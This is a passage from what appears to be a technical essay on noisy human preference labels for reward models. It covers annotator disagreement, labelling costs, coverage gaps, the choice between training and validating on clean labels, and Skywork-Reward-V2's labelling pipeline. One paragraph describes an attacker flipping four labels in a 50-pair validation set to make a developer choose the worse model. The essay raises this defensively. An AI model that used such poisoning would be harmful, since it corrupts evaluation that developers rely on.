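4. The labels do more good as a validation set than as training data.

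For ordinary chat data, cost is probably the smallest of the four problems, although it is the one that researchers studying noisy preferences worry about most. Kong and colleagues call the labelling labour-intensive, and Qu and colleagues say that clean preference data can be costly or unavailable.

### Whose judgement a clean label records

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues found that some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These pairs can't be near ties. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one answer has 356 words while the other has 53. No fact about necklaces determines which answer is better, so a "clean" label for this pair records the taste of whoever checked it.

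Adding annotators only gradually brings labels into line with what most users want. Suppose that 70% of users prefer answer A and that annotators make no mistakes. A single annotator picks B 30% of the time, so with one annotator per pair, about 15 of 50 such labels will contradict the majority preference. A majority of three annotators still picks B 22% of the time, and a majority of five picks it 16% of the time.

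High published agreement can hide these disagreements. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for a dataset of 40,476 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning chance level and 1 meaning perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more. But they computed it after keeping only the three closest judgements on each pair and dropping pairs where even those three were far apart. Suppose five annotators score a pair −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The three closest scores are 1, 2 and 2, so the dataset records near-perfect agreement that the second answer is better, although two of the five annotators preferred the first.

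Without such filtering, Zhang and colleagues found a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Filtering probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it, because the datasets and rating scales also differ.

The label also depends on who the annotators are and what someone has told them to do:

- In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one contractor's annotators mostly gave firm preferences and another's more often gave hedged ones. The researchers suggest that the contractors trained people differently, or that the second group had easier prompts.
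- He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, let 32 trained annotators choose "neutral". How often a person did so on helpfulness predicted how often they did so on harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73. Some people simply see more ties than others.
- In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), researchers prompted people to draw on their lived experience before labelling content for harm. The labels moved towards both ends of the scale, and annotators disagreed more about the same items.

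One solution is to define correctness by a written policy. The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2, the large reward-model project discussed earlier, followed a guideline for each pair instead of recording their own preferences. A language model drafted each guideline and a person checked it. This gives most pairs a correct label, but only because someone chose the policy. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may not capture minority preferences.

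Another option is to record how annotators split, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does by using the share who prefer an answer as the training target. A validation loss does not need the exact shares. If each label comes from a randomly chosen user, the average loss over many pairs is the same as it would be with them. Contested preferences therefore do little damage when clean labels are used to estimate an average. They are a much bigger problem for a method that reverses individual labels, because a contested pair has no correct label to restore.

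### What careful labels cost

Checking every pair in a large dataset is infeasible, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out, but checking a small set is affordable. Liu and colleagues report that each pair takes 10 seconds to 5 minutes, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70, so 500 pairs would cost $50 to $350.

Long answers take longer to compare. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) asked people to compare two long answers to a difficult question about a document. Just choosing between them took 419 seconds on average.

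Checking facts takes longer still. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), professional annotators spent about three minutes on each claim in an answer, even with a prepared list of web pages to consult. They marked only 20 of nearly 2,000 claims as unclear, so most claims can be judged true or false, but knowing which claims are true doesn't always show which answer is better.

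The table shows roughly how long one annotator would need. The first row assumes one minute per pair, within the range Liu and colleagues report, and the last row assumes each answer contains ten claims.

| Type of pair | 50 pairs | 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversations, 1 minute per pair | 50 minutes | 8 hours |
| Long answers, 7 minutes per pair | 6 hours | 58 hours |
| Answers with 20 claims to check | 50 hours | 500 hours |

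Experts charge more, but a small set of their labels is still affordable. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge legal documents written by a language model. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 scores against detailed marking criteria. Their time was valued at about $48,500, or about $16 per judgement. Comparing two documents took less than half as long as scoring one, so a comparison cost at most about $11 if the same mix of lawyers did both. Fifty would cost around $500.

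A single expert's label may not be clean. Yang and colleagues prompted the model to write each document at three levels of quality, and the lawyers' individual comparisons matched the intended order only 67% of the time. A lawyer who disagreed was not necessarily wrong, since the researchers set the order through the prompts. But if we take that order as correct and assume independent errors, a majority of three lawyers would be right 74% of the time and a majority of five 79%. Reaching 93% would take about 17 lawyers per pair and cost about $9,000 for 50 pairs. The combined judgements did recover the intended order well, with an average rank correlation of 0.91.

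The study by CH-Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with long answers. Annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.47, which corresponds to agreeing on nearly three pairs in four if they chose each side equally often. A single careful label on such answers is not much cleaner than the labels it is meant to check.

Such errors distort any estimate made from the clean set. People who relabelled Skywork's verified pairs without help from language models matched the verified label on 81% of the objective pairs. If a checker with that accuracy examines a dataset in which 20% of labels are wrong, and the errors are independent, the checker will disagree with 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.19 ≈ 31% of the labels. A developer who trusts the checker will then set the flip rate at 31% instead of 20%.

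Liu and colleagues found that non-experts could not judge some pairs, and concluded that language models with tools were the only practical option short of hiring experts. The clean label then depends on an outside judge, whose mistakes may be the same as those in the training data.

### What fifty pairs leave out

In the earlier example, where medical emergencies made up 2% of the data, 50 random clean pairs had a 36% chance of including no emergencies. Real datasets have many topics this rare. The table applies the same calculation to some of the categories in Skywork's data.

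| Category | Share of data | Expected in 50 pairs | Chance of none | Random pairs needed to expect 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 40.4% | 20 | almost zero | 124 |
| Maths | 7.5% | 3.8 | 2% | 667 |
| Creative writing | 4.1% | 2.1 | 12% | 1,220 |
| Reasoning | 2.2% | 1.1 | 33% | 2,273 |
| Planning | 0.62% | 0.3 | 73% | 8,065 |
| Role playing | 0.37% | 0.2 | 83% | 13,514 |

Drawing the same number of pairs from each category needs far fewer labels. Twelve categories with 25 pairs each need only 300, and weighting each category by its share of the data gives a fair overall estimate. But this only protects the categories someone thought to list, and Skywork's twelve do not include medical emergencies.

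Making the labels cleaner can also make the set less representative. Skywork's annotators prioritised objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs they could not decide. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it leaves too few pairs with medium or high controversy, which made up about 26% of the project's pairs. Qu and colleagues' theorem requires every kind of pair to have some chance of entering the clean set, and discarding undecidable pairs breaks that condition.

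Even a representative clean set goes out of date as users ask new questions and newer models write the answers. Suppose a model ranks 95% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 50% of pairs about emergencies. If emergencies are 2% of the data, its overall accuracy is 94%. If they grow to 20%, its accuracy falls to 86%, but accuracy measured on the old clean set is still 94%. A mismatched clean set also makes wrong labels harder to find, as Min and colleagues saw when they took their validation pairs from a different dataset.

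An attacker who can edit the clean set can do a lot of damage with a few changes, because each label counts for so much. Suppose a developer uses 50 clean pairs to choose between two models that disagree on ten of them, and the better model is right on eight of those ten. Flipping four of those eight labels changes the score from 8–2 to 4–6, and the developer picks the worse model. Four flips are enough whether the training set has a thousand pairs or a million. Replacing the whole set could do more damage, because badly chosen validation pairs can reverse a detector's ranking, as they did in Min and colleagues' length test. But 50 pairs are far easier to guard than a large dataset, and several people can check them independently.

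### Training on the clean labels instead

Anyone who has clean labels could train on them directly. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, tested this on eight English datasets for classifying text and finding names in it. The noisy training labels came from simple rules, such as keyword matches. They compared plain training on the clean validation set with several methods for handling noise, including the sample-weighting method of Ren and colleagues.

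With fewer than five clean examples per class, one of the best noise-handling methods did better than training on the clean examples. With 10 to 20 per class, training on the clean examples did better on most of the classification tasks. For finding names, this took 50 to 400 clean sentences.

The best simple method trained first on the noisy data and then on the clean examples. It matched or beat the more elaborate methods, even with five clean examples per class. With 50 per class, the noisy data added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

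Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced these results but attributed them to easy benchmarks. They built harder tasks with better labelling rules. On two of these, training on clean labels alone needed more than 1,000 examples to catch up. On a third, about unfair terms in online contracts, it had not caught up even with all 200 available labels.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. One of the harder tasks has 77 classes, so 1,000 labels are only 13 per class, close to the earlier estimate. The method that stayed ahead on the contract task also finished by training on the clean labels. *Stronger Than You Think* therefore makes a good case for keeping the noisy data, but a weaker one for using clean labels only for validation.

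Neither study used preference pairs. A preference has only two possible labels, but what makes an answer better may differ between poems, contracts and code. The number of examples per class is therefore a poor guide to how many clean pairs are enough. PerpCorrect's results include no run trained on the clean pairs alone, so they don't settle the question either.

Ren and colleagues' image experiments support using clean data for validation: learned weights beat ordinary training followed by training on the clean images in all four tests. Pre-training probably explains the different result on text. Zhu and colleagues found that models pre-trained on little text quickly fitted the wrong labels, while those pre-trained on a lot of text first learned patterns that matched the clean labels. Modern language models are pre-trained on far more text than any of these, which favours training on the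 clean pairs over using them for validation.

Choosing one setting takes less information than adjusting a whole model, but Zhu and colleagues report that overfitting to the clean examples did not hurt performance on new ones.

The strongest reply is that someone has to measure the result on pairs that weren't used for training. Even pairs used only to choose settings can overstate accuracy. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and tests each on 50 clean pairs. If the test errors were independent, the highest-scoring setting would appear to be about 91% accurate. The errors are partly shared when every setting is tested on the same pairs, so the real inflation is smaller, but a final test still needs pairs that weren't used to choose the setting.

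When label flips are random, developers can rank models correctly with a large noisy validation set and use the clean pairs for training. But in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, choosing settings on noisy validation labels was no better than choosing them at random. This makes sense if a keyword rule makes the same mistakes in the training and validation labels, because a model that copies the rule then gets the highest score. If annotators share a bias, developers need clean labels for validation too.

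Zhu and colleagues found that clean examples helped most when about half of them contradicted the noisy labels, and that performance declined substantially once more than 70% agreed with those labels. In a dataset with 20% flips, 80% of random clean pairs will agree with the recorded labels. A developer who plans to train on clean labels should therefore spend much of the labelling budget on pairs whose recorded labels look wrong. A random sample is still right for measuring the flip rate or testing the final model.

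### How Skywork-Reward-V2 stretches human labels

In practice, large projects do not confine human labels to validation. Liu and colleagues used theirs in four ways:

1. They trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and chose the best version by its accuracy on human-verified pairs.
2. They looked for verified pairs that this model got wrong or was unsure about, and retrieved similar pairs from the unverified data. A misjudged pair brought in eight new ones. A correct judgement made with probability p brought in 8(1 − p), rounded up, so one made with 70% confidence brought in three.
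3. Language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.
4. After eight rounds, they trained a second reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. It then helped to filter tens of millions of other pairs without further human work.

To test whether human guidance mattered, the researchers repeated the eight rounds with only language models and the current reward model filtering the data. The average benchmark score reached about 74, compared with 83 for the full procedure, which also reversed the labels of some rejected pairs. The earlier doubts about overlap between the project's data and its benchmarks apply to these scores too, but a separate comparison with people's judgements also suggests that human guidance helped. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the final filter kept and 92% of those it reversed. For a filter built from two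 older Skywork reward models, the figures were 71% and 60%.

Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At that pace they would have labelled roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, at a cost of between $8,000 and $82,000. That number of pairs is far more than PerpCorrect's 50, but at most 0.3% of the collection's 40 million.

There may be less laborious ways to get pairs with known labels. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the passages they disliked and had a language model rewrite them one at a time. Each rewrite gives a new pair in which the revised answer should be better. Marking passages and explaining the choices added only 9% to the annotation time, and each comparison led to about ten pairs instead of one. Some labels may still be wrong, because a half-revised answer can be inconsistent and worse than the original. The pairs also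 cover only the flaws that someone marked, so they would be better for training a helper model than for estimating the flip rate.

### Light, heavy and impossible cases

The need for clean labels is easy to meet when a written policy or a checkable fact decides which answer is better, the prompts come from one stable domain, and the labels are needed only to answer a simple question. A company that wants to know whether its annotators overrate long answers about refunds could label 100 short pairs in an afternoon. If the errors are random, it may not need clean labels, since it can rank its models with noisy ones.

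The need for clean labels becomes a burden when a developer wants reliable figures for many topics. Measuring the flip rate to within about four percentage points takes around 500 pairs per topic. For ten topics with two annotators per pair, that is 10,000 judgements, which take more than 1,100 hours if the answers are long. Annotators for specialist subjects cost more per hour, low agreement means more annotators are needed, and part of the work has to be repeated when the prompts change. Academic groups often can't afford this, though large laboratories can.

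Spending more on labels doesn't help when a method must decide which individual labels to reverse and people disagree for good reasons. The developer can set a policy for resolving such disagreements, or train on the split between annotators, but can't discover a single correct label. Developers also can't build a clean set for answers that no available person can judge. Outside judges and consistency tests can still supply a training signal for those answers, but without some trusted labels nobody can measure how often that signal is wrong.
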